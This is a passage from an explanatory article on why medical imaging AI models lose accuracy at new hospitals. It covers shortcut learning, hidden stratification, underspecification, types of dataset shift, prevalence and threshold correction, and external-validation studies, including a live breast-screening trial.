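Hospital and disease were strongly associated in the Zech study, but each hospital had patients with and without pneumonia. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained models on data without that overlap. They took images of COVID-19 from one source and images of other patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* by Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) notes that several teams compared COVID-19 patients, who were on average over 40, with children aged one to five. A model could do well on such data by recognising chest size.

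In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a system of this kind to find out what it had learnt. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 radiographs, gathered from journal figures and websites, with the 112,120 NIH radiographs. For the second, which they intended to be fairer, they took both the 1,596 COVID-19 images and the 96,270 others from the Valencia region of Spain. The two groups still differed in some ways, because the negative images came from a single hospital and an earlier period.

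DeGrave and colleagues trained a model on each dataset and tested it on both. In their plots, one model's AUC fell from 0.992 on new images from its own dataset to 0.76 on the other dataset, and the second model's fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The models lost about half of their advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5), despite the better-matched Spanish images.

The team checked two other possible causes of the drop between datasets. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network did not explain it. COVID-19 might also have been harder to see in the Spanish patients, who were diagnosed by laboratory tests, than in the cases from journals, which tend to print striking examples. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

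They then edited images to test individual cues. In one pair, they swapped the markers for the patient's left or right side between an image with COVID-19 and an image without it. The swap raised the negative image's score from about one in a million to 50%. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised it more. The marker swap also lowered the positive image's score more than any random swap did, but only from 99.995% to about 99%, so the model would still have flagged it. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, because the researchers changed the marker and left the lungs alone. It shows that the marker affected the scores of these two images, but not how much the marker mattered on average.

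The models had probably also learnt some real signs of disease. The team trained a separate network to make negative images resemble positive ones. This network altered the whiteness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and changed the edges of the images.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues tried to remove these distractions. They used images as close to the raw data as possible, cropped them to the lungs and trained a model to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. With German COVID-19 images and NIH pneumonia images, the AUC was 1.00 on new images from the same sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUC below 0.5 means that the model ranked patients with COVID-19 below the others more often than not, so the cues it had learnt were misleading on those images. When both groups of images came from the Valencia region, the AUC fell from 0.96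 on the same sources to 0.63 on others.

External validation exposed these shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it may miss others. Suppose men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets. A model that recognises a patient's sex would then score above chance on both, without detecting any disease. The team trained networks to recognise sex, or whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front, and these reached AUCs of at least 0.949 even on the dataset they had not seen. Patient positioning also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. Some of the remaining AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts too. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance, although they had no direct way to measure that share. The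 study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, according to the team's computer science department (Allen School, 2021).

### Traces of treatment and suspicion

The shortcuts most likely to survive external validation come from medical practice common to nearly all hospitals. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and it can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on a radiograph. Since doctors often take another image after inserting the drain, many radiographs labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already have a drain.

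*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

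| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The AUC of 0.87 for all cases mostly reflects performance on patients whose doctors already know about the pneumothorax. The model ranked untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most, below healthy patients in 23% of pairs, compared with 6% for patients with drains. This comparison can't establish that the drains caused the difference, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the size of the pneumothorax. A test at another hospital might produce an equally high AUC if most of its cases also had drains. The model could still fail in either hospital's emergency department, where patients arrive without drains.

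Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, in which a single label covers distinct subgroups that nobody has recorded separately. It can cause failures even when the model has not learned a shortcut. They also studied a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 fractures of one less common type. These groups are too small to affect the average much, but subtle fractures are the ones a doctor is most likely to miss without help.

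The team tried three ways of finding such subgroups. An expert can list them in advance and label them, but may leave out an important one. A radiologist can look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the team found the chest drains. A program can also group images that the network represents similarly and compare the groups' error rates. In the pneumothorax cases, this produced one group with few errors, in which 84% of the images had drains, and another with many errors, in which 17% did. This method helped little with radiographs of shoulders, arms and hands, where the proportion with metal implants was almost the same in both groups (26% and 29%).

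These failures remain difficult to find. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the subgroups in which models fail do not always match the information developers have about patients and images. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes failures linked to properties of the image signal that clinical records don't contain. Automatic grouping may miss these failures too, because training encourages a network to discard variation that seems irrelevant to the label.

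Doctors can also leave signs of their suspicions in images, as when a surgeon marks the skin around a worrying mole with violet ink before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether such ink affected a melanoma detector trained on more than 120,000 close-up images of skin and already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink. The ink raised the detector's melanoma scores and led it to falsely flag significantly more of the 107 harmless moles, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019).

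D'Amour and colleagues use this case to explain why better fitting can't remove such a shortcut. The surgeon may have known something that the photograph doesn't show, such as how quickly the mole had grown. The ink then adds information about the diagnosis, and the model with the lowest possible error on the training distribution has to use it. But the software is supposed to help decide which moles are suspicious, so in a clinic nobody will have marked them yet.

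### When equally good models behave differently

In such a case, any sufficiently accurate model will learn the shortcut, so two models trained in the same way should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues found that they often don't. They attribute this to underspecification, where one training procedure, applied to the same data, can produce many different models with practically equal test scores. Suppose two cues nearly always occur together in the training images. A model can rely on either one or both, and its test score will be about the same because the cues occur together in the test set too.

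One of their examples is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so only this difference can be estimated from the data. The rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.4 and D = 5, but also if β = 0.3 and D = 10. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, and more data from those weeks would not show which is right. But the first version predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 30%.

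Training adjusts millions of numbers in a neural network, and their random starting values can influence their final values. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks to classify everyday photographs, changing only these starting values. On ordinary test images, the networks' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Small differences in accuracy between networks on the ordinary images were a poor predictor of their accuracy on the pixelated ones.

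They repeated the experiment with ten models for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. The models again differed only in their random starting values. Their AUCs were similar on the standard test set of 3,712 images, but varied more on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The smaller number of images did not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one, so an operating threshold that suited one model could have been wrong for the other.

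A similar experiment with ten skin-disease models gave weaker evidence. The models' accuracy differed more on some skin types than it did overall, but chance could explain the extra variation in all of these except one of the darker skin types (798 images, p = 0.03). The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

These results mean that a developer who retrains a retinal model and gets the same test score can't assume it will behave as before on images from an unfamiliar camera. But if many models score equally well, some of them may rely on the right signs, and D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers could favour those without losing accuracy on familiar data. Giving up the surgical ink shortcut, by contrast, lowers the internal test score. To identify the models that rely on the right signs, developers need images in which the competing cues no longer occur together.

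## Which differences between training and clinical data matter, and what does each do?

Cues that occur together in the training data may not occur together at a new hospital, because its scanners, patients or labels differ. The effect depends on which of these has changed. Some changes leave the ranking of patients intact and make only the operating threshold wrong, which a hospital can often correct with simple arithmetic. Others change what the label means, and a hospital cannot correct for that using the images alone.

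### Five kinds of dataset shift

Castro and colleagues classify the differences using the image X, the label Y and the patient's true anatomy Z, which nobody observes directly and the image measures imperfectly. When the label is a disease that alters the image, the data arise in three steps. Patients have the disease with frequency P(Y), the disease changes their anatomy according to P(Z|Y), and a scanner turns the anatomy into an image according to P(X|Z). When the label is somebody's reading of the image, the steps are instead P(Z), P(X|Z) and P(Y|X). Any step can differ between hospitals, and because both sequences include the scanner step, P(X|Z), there are five kinds of shift.

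| Shift | What changes | Example | What fails | Correctable without new labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z) | Younger patients than in the training data | Average accuracy, though individual scores can stay valid | Often needs no correction |
| Annotation | P(Y\|X) | Radiologists who call more doubtful shadows pneumonia | The meaning of the label | No |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | A clinic with fewer cases of the disease | Calibration and threshold, but not ranking | Yes, given the new prevalence |
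| Manifestation | P(Z\|Y) | Patients scanned at an earlier stage of the disease | Possibly everything, including ranking | Not without strong assumptions |
| Acquisition | P(X\|Z) | A new make of mammography machine | Often the threshold, sometimes the ranking | Often in part |

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) uses different names: covariate, label, conditional and concept shift. It has no separate variable for anatomy, so differences between scanners fall under both covariate and conditional shift. The five-part version separates a change in the machine from a change in the disease, which is useful because a hospital can do much more about the machine.

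### When the patients or the labels differ

Population shift can lower measured accuracy even when the label is a radiologist's reading, although in theory it should then be harmless because P(Y|X) need not change with the patients. Suppose the labels in the earlier table of scores are such readings, and a second hospital has many more ambiguous images. Of its 1,000 patients, 20 score 0.80, 200 score 0.50, 480 score 0.10 and 300 score 0.01. Each score still matches the share of images with that score that radiologists would label pneumonia, but the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.84. At a threshold of 0.3, sensitivity drops from 75% to 69% and specificity from 95% to 88%.

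Real models fall short of this ideal in two ways. First, a model that is too simple fits common kinds of image at the expense of rare ones, which may be common at another hospital. Developers can reduce this problem by weighting each training image by P_new(X)/P_train(X), which requires images from the new hospital but no diagnoses. Second, the training data may lack some kinds of patient altogether, and weighting can't fix this because there are no images of those patients to weight.

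In practice, population shift is also hard to separate from other changes. *The silent trial* describes a kidney-imaging model whose performance dropped sharply when researchers tested it on current patients. These patients were younger than those in the original data, at 35 weeks on average against 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The images also looked different, even after identical processing. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs improved the AUC only slightly and did not change the other measures. Age and side were therefore probably not the main problem, or the model needed more than two extra inputs to adjust for them.

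Annotation shift is a change in the labelling rule. Examples include the more liberal labelling program at Mount Sinai, a different grading scale, and images labelled by trainees instead of senior radiologists. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the rule changed, and somebody may have to relabel part of the data. Abdelsamea and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) the most severe form of shift. That is true for prediction, but the harm to patients depends on the reason for the change. If two hospitals have the same patients and images and differ only in how their radiologists word a doubtful finding, the software's flags are equally useful at both, even though its measured accuracy will differ.

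Manifestation shift is a difference in how the disease itself appears. In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) give the example of two regions that refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease. A model trained mostly on advanced cases may never have learnt the early signs. If so, it will rank early cases poorly, and changing the decision threshold cannot correct that. A model trained on both regions can recognise each region by traces of its scanners and look for the signs of disease usual there, but this stops working once the referral policies change. Jones and colleagues consider it unclear whether any general remedy exists apart from collecting better data. They contrast this with breast cancer, which looks different in men and women because breast density differs. That difference is biological and will persist, so a model should use it.

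### Working out the effect of prevalence

In the study by Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had the pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at both prevalences. Its results for 1,000 patients would be as follows.

| | 34.2% prevalence | 1.2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 342 | 12 |
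| Correct flags | 308 | 11 |
| False alarms | 66 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 10% |

When only the prevalence of a disease falls, sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't change, because they don't depend on the relative numbers of patients with and without the disease. But a radiologist used to four out of five flags being correct could now find that nine out of ten are wrong.

The scores are also too high at the lower prevalence, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. The odds of disease given an image are the product of two factors. One is how much more often such an image occurs with the disease than without it, P(X|Y=1)/P(X|Y=0), and the other is the odds of disease before anyone sees the image. Only the second factor has changed. If p is the model's score, and π_train and π_new are the two prevalences, the corrected probability is

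p_new = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

where a = π_new/π_train and b = (1 − π_new)/(1 − π_train).

A drop in pneumonia prevalence from 34.2% to 1.2% gives a = 0.035 and b = 1.50. A score of 0.50 becomes 0.023, and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.17. To flag patients whose probability of pneumonia exceeds 0.3, the hospital has to flag those with original scores above about 0.95.

As in the earlier example, the correction assumes that P(X|Y) is the same at both hospitals, for patients with and without pneumonia. It also assumes that the scores were already calibrated. Mount Sinai and NIH would violate the first assumption because they differed in their machines and labelling programs as well as in prevalence.

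The hospital must also know its own prevalence. It may have suitable records or epidemiological studies. Otherwise, it can work backwards from the share of patients the software flags, using the known sensitivity and specificity:

π_new = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the software flags 10.96% of patients at the second hospital, which gives the correct prevalence of (0.1096 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.012, or 1.2%. When the disease is rare, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change this estimate greatly. If the false-alarm rate at the second hospital were really 11% instead of 10%, the estimate would be 2.4%, twice the true prevalence.

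Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this kind of correction on 30 medical image classification tasks, including X-rays, brain scans and endoscopy. They calibrated neural networks on development data and tested them on a set in which every class was equally common. Then they drew new test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. As the imbalance grew, calibration generally worsened and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best ones, but the AUC stayed stable, as the theory predicts.

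Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method, did not solve the problem. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, which makes all scores more or less extreme but leaves a score of 0.50 at 0.50. A change in prevalence requires moving every score in the same direction. When Godau and colleagues added a term that allows this shift and weighted the classes by the ratio of new to old prevalence, calibration error stayed close to zero. The average penalty for wrong decisions fell by 25% compared with no recalibration. The method still worked when the assumed prevalences were slightly wrong.

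The new test sets came from the same pool of images as the development data, so P(X|Y) was the same by design. The experiment therefore shows that the correction works when its main assumption holds, but it doesn't measure how often the assumption holds between real hospitals. Few researchers seem to try the correction. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same datasets, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

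### A new scanner

Acquisition shift can also make a model's threshold unsuitable without affecting how well the model ranks cases. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a breast cancer detector and set its threshold on mammograms from one make of machine, so that sensitivity equalled specificity. When they tested it on three other makes, the AUC held up on each, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially.

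They corrected this without any diagnoses by matching percentiles. For example, the method replaces a score at the 95th percentile on the new machine with the 95th percentile score on the original machine. On one make, this raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) from 0.295 to 0.651. On the other two, the index barely changed, from 0.599 to 0.594 and from 0.644 to 0.640, because the correction mostly traded sensitivity for specificity or the reverse. Mammograms from as few as 250 women on the new machine were enough. The mammograms from the make with the large improvement were taken in Hungary and those from the original machine in the UK, so differences between the patients may have caused some of the shift.

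Percentile matching cannot improve the ranking, because it keeps all patients in the same order. It also assumes that the disease is about equally common among the patients imaged on each machine, and it does harm if that is wrong. In the earlier example, the software rightly flagged fewer patients at the clinic, 64 instead of the usual 120, because only 20 in 1,000 had pneumonia. Percentile matching would raise the scores until the software flagged 120 again, at least 100 of them falsely. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when nobody knows what caused the shift. If the new prevalence is known, they suggest resampling the original cases to match it.

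The number of flags can therefore fall because the scanner has lowered the scores or because fewer patients are ill. Staff should raise the scores again only in the first case, but they may not be able to tell from the scores alone which case it is. Jones and colleagues make the general point that different causes of bias can be indistinguishable in the data yet require different remedies.

When several devices scan the same tissue slide, the tissue and diagnosis stay the same, so any differences between the scans must come from acquisition. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses such scans to learn a correction, which brought the models' internal representations of the same tissue 16% to 39% closer together. Closer representations may not lead to better diagnoses. Radiologists can rarely make this comparison, since a second radiograph exposes the patient to more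 radiation.

Several shifts can also combine to create a shortcut. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men, then used on conventional scans of older men. Both the image quality and the patients' anatomy change. A model trained on data in which these differences occur together may use image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

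### How patients enter the training data

Training data can be misleading even about the hospital that supplied them if some patients were more likely than others to be included. This is selection bias in the broad sense, and its effect depends on what determined the selection.

Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas, and doctors biopsy only the moles that look suspicious.

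| | Melanoma | Harmless | Share with melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Looks harmless | 10 | 9,400 | 0.1% |

The training data contain only the 590 suspicious moles. Among moles that look like these, 15% are melanomas both in the data and in the clinic, so selection by appearance has not distorted P(Y|X). But the data contain no examples of the other 9,410 moles, so the model's scores for them are guesswork. A test on biopsied moles doesn't reveal this, and because it leaves out the ten melanomas that look harmless, it can overstate the share of melanomas that the model would find in the clinic.

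Suppose doctors also biopsy a harmless-looking mole if the patient reports that it has grown. Among harmless-looking moles, this applies to eight of the ten melanomas and 94 of the 9,400 harmless moles. Of the 102 harmless-looking moles now in the data, 8% are melanomas. A model trained on these data would give harmless-looking moles a score of about 0.08, when the true figure is 0.001. The mole's appearance and the disease (through growth) now both affect which moles enter the data, and this changes the association between them. In the clinic, suspicious moles are about 140 times as likely as harmless-looking ones to be melanomas, but in the data they are only about twice as likely. Castro and colleagues reserve the term "selection bias" for this case. Correcting it usually requires knowing how the selection worked or recording the other factors involved, such as growth.

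Selection by diagnosis alone is easier to deal with. If developers collect every melanoma and an equal number of randomly chosen harmless moles, each group still looks as it does in the clinic. Only the prevalence is wrong, and the formula above corrects it. Developers often cause this shift by balancing the classes before training.

### A bound on the error at a new hospital

A hospital may not know which of these shifts it has. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error at a new site that applies whatever the cause. For any model h from a set H of possible models,

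ε_new(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½ d + λ

The error rate at the new hospital, ε_new(h), is at most the sum of three terms. The first is the model's error rate on the distribution it was trained on. The second, ½ d, measures how differently the images are distributed at the two sites. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree at one site and how often they disagree at the other. The third, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates at the two sites that any single model in H could achieve. With a finite sample of images, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the sample grows.

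If a model has a 5% error rate in training, ½ d is 3% and λ is 2%, its error rate at the new hospital can't exceed 10%. More similar images make d smaller, which lowers this limit.

However, the bound is only an upper limit, so a large d does not imply a large error. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise hospitals, and it could tell NIH and Mount Sinai apart almost perfectly. For any set H that includes such a network and a model that never flags anyone, ½ d is close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. Yet the AUC of the pneumonia model trained at NIH fell only from 0.750 there to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Images can differ in many ways that barely affect a model's decisions, such as a border that it ignores, so a model can perform well even when clinical data are not similar to its training data.

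A small d isn't sufficient either, because λ can still be large. Suppose two hospitals have exactly the same distribution of images, so that d is zero, but 20% of the images contain a doubtful shadow that only the first hospital's radiologists label pneumonia. A model that is always right at the first hospital is then wrong on 20% of the images at the second. No single model can match both hospitals' labels, and λ is 20%. Staff can estimate d without any diagnoses, by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' images apart, but they need labels from the new hospital to find λ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly concludes that adapting a model to a new site often depends entirely on assumptions about unobservable quantities.

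Making the images more alike can even increase λ. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show this with an example in which each case is a single number. At the first site the numbers lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. At the second they lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is always right at both sites. Adding 1 to every number from the first site and subtracting 1 from every number from the second makes the two sets look identical, with both between 0 and 1. But the positive cases are now in the upper half at the first site and the lower half at the second. Any rule is therefore wrong about each number at exactly one of the sites, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

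Differences in prevalence cause a similar problem. If engineers processed the images to make the two hospitals' distributions identical, any model would flag the same share of patients at both. That share can't match the pneumonia rates at both hospitals, which are 34.2% and 1.2%, so the model's error rates at the two must add up to at least 33 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general limit of this kind.

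### Dividing the loss between scanners and annotators

The bound combines all differences between the images into one number, so a hospital can't tell from it what to fix. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, tried to measure how much of a model's loss of accuracy came from acquisition and how much from annotation. They used brain scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis from four centres, on which seven annotators had outlined the damaged areas. The outlines are readings of the images, so changing the annotator changes P(Y|X).

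The method estimates how accurate the model would be if only one of the two had changed. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the old setting from the new one, and used the results to give more weight to training cases that resembled the new setting in only that respect. Because the effect of one change can depend on whether the other has already happened, they averaged over both orders. In an invented example, a model scores 0.80 originally, 0.76 with a new annotator, 0.72 with a new scanner and 0.65 with both. The new annotator lowers the score by 0.04 if that change comes first and by 0.07 if it comes second, an average of 0.055. The new scanner lowers it by 0.08 or 0.11, an average of 0.095. The two averages add up to the full loss of 0.15.

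In one experiment, the model was trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's. In the other, it was trained on data from three centres and tested on data from the fourth. The table gives the estimated contributions to the change in the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outlines and the annotator's.

| | Due to annotation | Due to acquisition |
|---|---|---|
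| New annotator | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 1.6% ± 7.1% |
| New centre | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 6.5% ± 9.1% |

In each experiment, the larger share went to the change the researchers had made on purpose, which is some evidence that the method works. Gordaliza and colleagues recommend standardising annotation when hospitals label differently, and harmonising scanners when the machines differ. But the spread exceeds the average in every cell of the table, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular pair of annotators or centres. The researchers have also not yet tested the method on artificial data with known true contributions.

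The attribution also depends on the causal diagram, which has one path for scanners and one for annotators but no separate path for differences between patients. If the fourth centre's patients had smaller or fewer damaged areas, the method would probably attribute the resulting drop in performance to image acquisition, and a hospital that responded by harmonising its scanners would not reverse the drop.

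## How much accuracy is lost in practice, and when does it hold?

When Gordaliza and colleagues changed the annotator or the centre, their brain-scan model lost about 9% of its overlap score on average, though the loss varied widely. Reviews covering many kinds of image have also found that the typical loss is moderate, but that some models lose almost nothing and a few become useless.

### Losses across many studies

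The best-known count, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), covers an older generation of models. It includes 83 studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that tested neural networks on external data. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) performed worse on external data than on internal data. The researchers called a fall of at least 0.05 "modest" and a fall of at least 0.10 "substantial". The numbers of algorithms below are derived from the full breakdown by AUC in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*

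| Change on external data | Algorithms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 | 1% |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 | 3% |
| Less than 0.05 either way | 40 | 47% |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 | 24% |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 | 24% |

The 81% therefore includes 28 algorithms whose AUC fell by less than 0.05. If an AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.85, the model ranks the healthy patient above the diseased one in 15% of healthy-diseased pairs instead of 10%. If it falls to 0.80, the share doubles to 20%, which is still far below the 50% expected by chance.

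Some of the differences must also be due to chance, because the external datasets were much smaller than the development datasets. In a test as small as the one at Indiana in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, measured accuracy can easily fall or rise by a "modest" amount even when the model's true accuracy is unchanged.

Yu and colleagues especially distrusted the rises. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, they warned that an external dataset may contain only easy cases, or may include markers or printed text that reveal the diagnosis. The largest rise was on a public collection of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples.

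The review could not produce a meaningful average loss because the studies covered different diseases and used different measures. Only three of them collected any data prospectively. Gao, in *Exploring Model Generalizability*, adds that only 83 of the 6,018 papers reviewed (1.4%) used external data. An RSNA summary of the review also lists publication bias as a possible problem. If developers tend not to publish poor external results, the true losses are larger.

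Other reviews report losses of a similar size. In *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), performance fell by 6% on average across 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and 78% of the studies reported a drop of 10% or less. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reports a median fall in accuracy of 0.064 across 27 studies that used data from outside centres, with the middle half of the falls between 0.031 and 0.118. Some recent models lost less. Among the six studies in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, the AUC of a commercial prostate-cancer detector fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and that of a chest CT model from 0.91 to 0.90.

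Hospitals would benefit if they could predict the loss from a model's published description. Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the loss, including the size of the development dataset and the number of institutions that supplied it. *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026), a July preprint, describes a more direct attempt to predict the loss. The researchers took 100 imaging studies, in which the median fall in AUC was about 0.09, and recorded 13 features of each, such as the number of training images and the type of network. They then trained a program to predict each study's fall from these features and tested it on studies left out of its training.

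R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing the average every time, and negative for anything worse. The program's predictions had an R² of −0.34 with three features. With all 13, R² was −0.61, which means the total squared error was 61% larger than if the program had always guessed the average.

The result doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that papers leave out the details that matter, because a flexible program trained on only 100 examples can learn so much noise that it predicts less accurately than the average would, even if some of the features are informative. The data are also questionable, because the search returned exactly 100 records and the researchers excluded none, which is very unusual for a systematic review. Still, neither this preprint nor the review by Yu and colleagues gives a hospital a way to estimate from a paper how much accuracy it would lose.

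### What a collapse looks like

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven types of neural network on each of four public collections of chest radiographs, then tested every network on all four. The collections came from a hospital in Boston, a hospital in Stanford, the NIH and a hospital in Spain. In several cases the AUC fell close to 0.5, which is low enough to call a collapse. The AUCs below are averages over six labels, and each range covers the seven networks.

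| Training data | Same collection | Boston | Stanford | NIH | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.76–0.89 | – | 0.50–0.58 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.49–0.86 |
| Stanford | 0.74–0.85 | 0.56–0.70 | – | 0.48–0.61 | 0.54–0.88 |
| NIH | 0.87–0.92 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.48–0.54 | – | 0.72–0.90 |
| Spain | 0.92–0.94 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.53–0.65 | 0.81–0.83 | – |

Networks trained in Boston ranked Stanford's patients little better than chance. Different labelling rules probably don't explain this, because the same text-processing program labelled both collections. Rafferty and Rajan mention other possible causes, including differences in patients and in how each institution shrank the images and adjusted their contrast before release. One of these networks still reached an AUC of 0.86 on the Spanish images, while another with a different design reached 0.49 after training on the same data.

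Rafferty and Rajan also set thresholds on the training collection and left them unchanged. One Stanford network had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 79% on Stanford images. On the Boston images, its sensitivity rose to 90%, but its specificity fell to 32%. A hospital looking only at sensitivity would have thought the model had improved. Raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but no threshold could have made the model useful, because its AUC had fallen from 0.83 to 0.56.

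These were research models, each trained on one collection from one institution. Commercial developers often train on images from many hospitals and several makes of machine, so their products may be less prone to this kind of failure, though they can still have the wrong threshold.

### A threshold set on 2016 data

In UK breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a panel usually settles disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Google's mammography system could replace the second reader. The researchers, from Google and several NHS hospitals, first ran the system on past mammograms of 115,973 women from five screening services and compared its decisions with the first reader's original ones.

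| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 54.1% | 94.3% |
| First reader | 43.7% | 95.2% |

Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. Of the 2,001 cancers, screening found 876 at the time of the mammogram. Another 336 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening visits, and the remaining 789 were found at the next visit. The AI system flagged 91% of the 876 but only 25% of each of the other two groups, for a total of about 1,082 cancers, or 54%. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the first mammogram.

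The system's performance held up at all five services. But Kelly and colleagues had chosen a separate threshold for each service, using earlier mammograms from that service. They also had to replace women in the study whose images Google had already used to train or test the system. The result is therefore good evidence that the system works with locally chosen thresholds, but weaker evidence that it would work at a new hospital with its default settings.

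The difference between scanners in these data was already a warning sign. The system recalled (flagged for further tests) 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine, but 10.9% of those scanned on a newer model from the same manufacturer.

The researchers then connected the system to 12 screening sites run by two London services, between November 2023 and February 2024. It read 9,266 women's mammograms as they arrived, but its output did not affect their care. The initial thresholds came from the 2016 data. After about two weeks, the system was recalling far more women than the first readers were, so the researchers raised the thresholds.

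| | AI recall, old threshold | First reader, same period | AI recall, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The target was an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. Service 1 just met it, but Service 2's rate was still more than three points above the target, even though the new threshold came from that service's own recent images.

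The AUC, measured for each breast separately, was 0.98 in both the past and the live data. The system therefore still ranked the images as well as before, but the old threshold was in the wrong place. The live figure is based on only 73 cancers, all found by the usual screening process, so it can't show whether the system had become worse at finding cancers that people miss. The comparison is still fair because the researchers used the same kind of definition for both figures.

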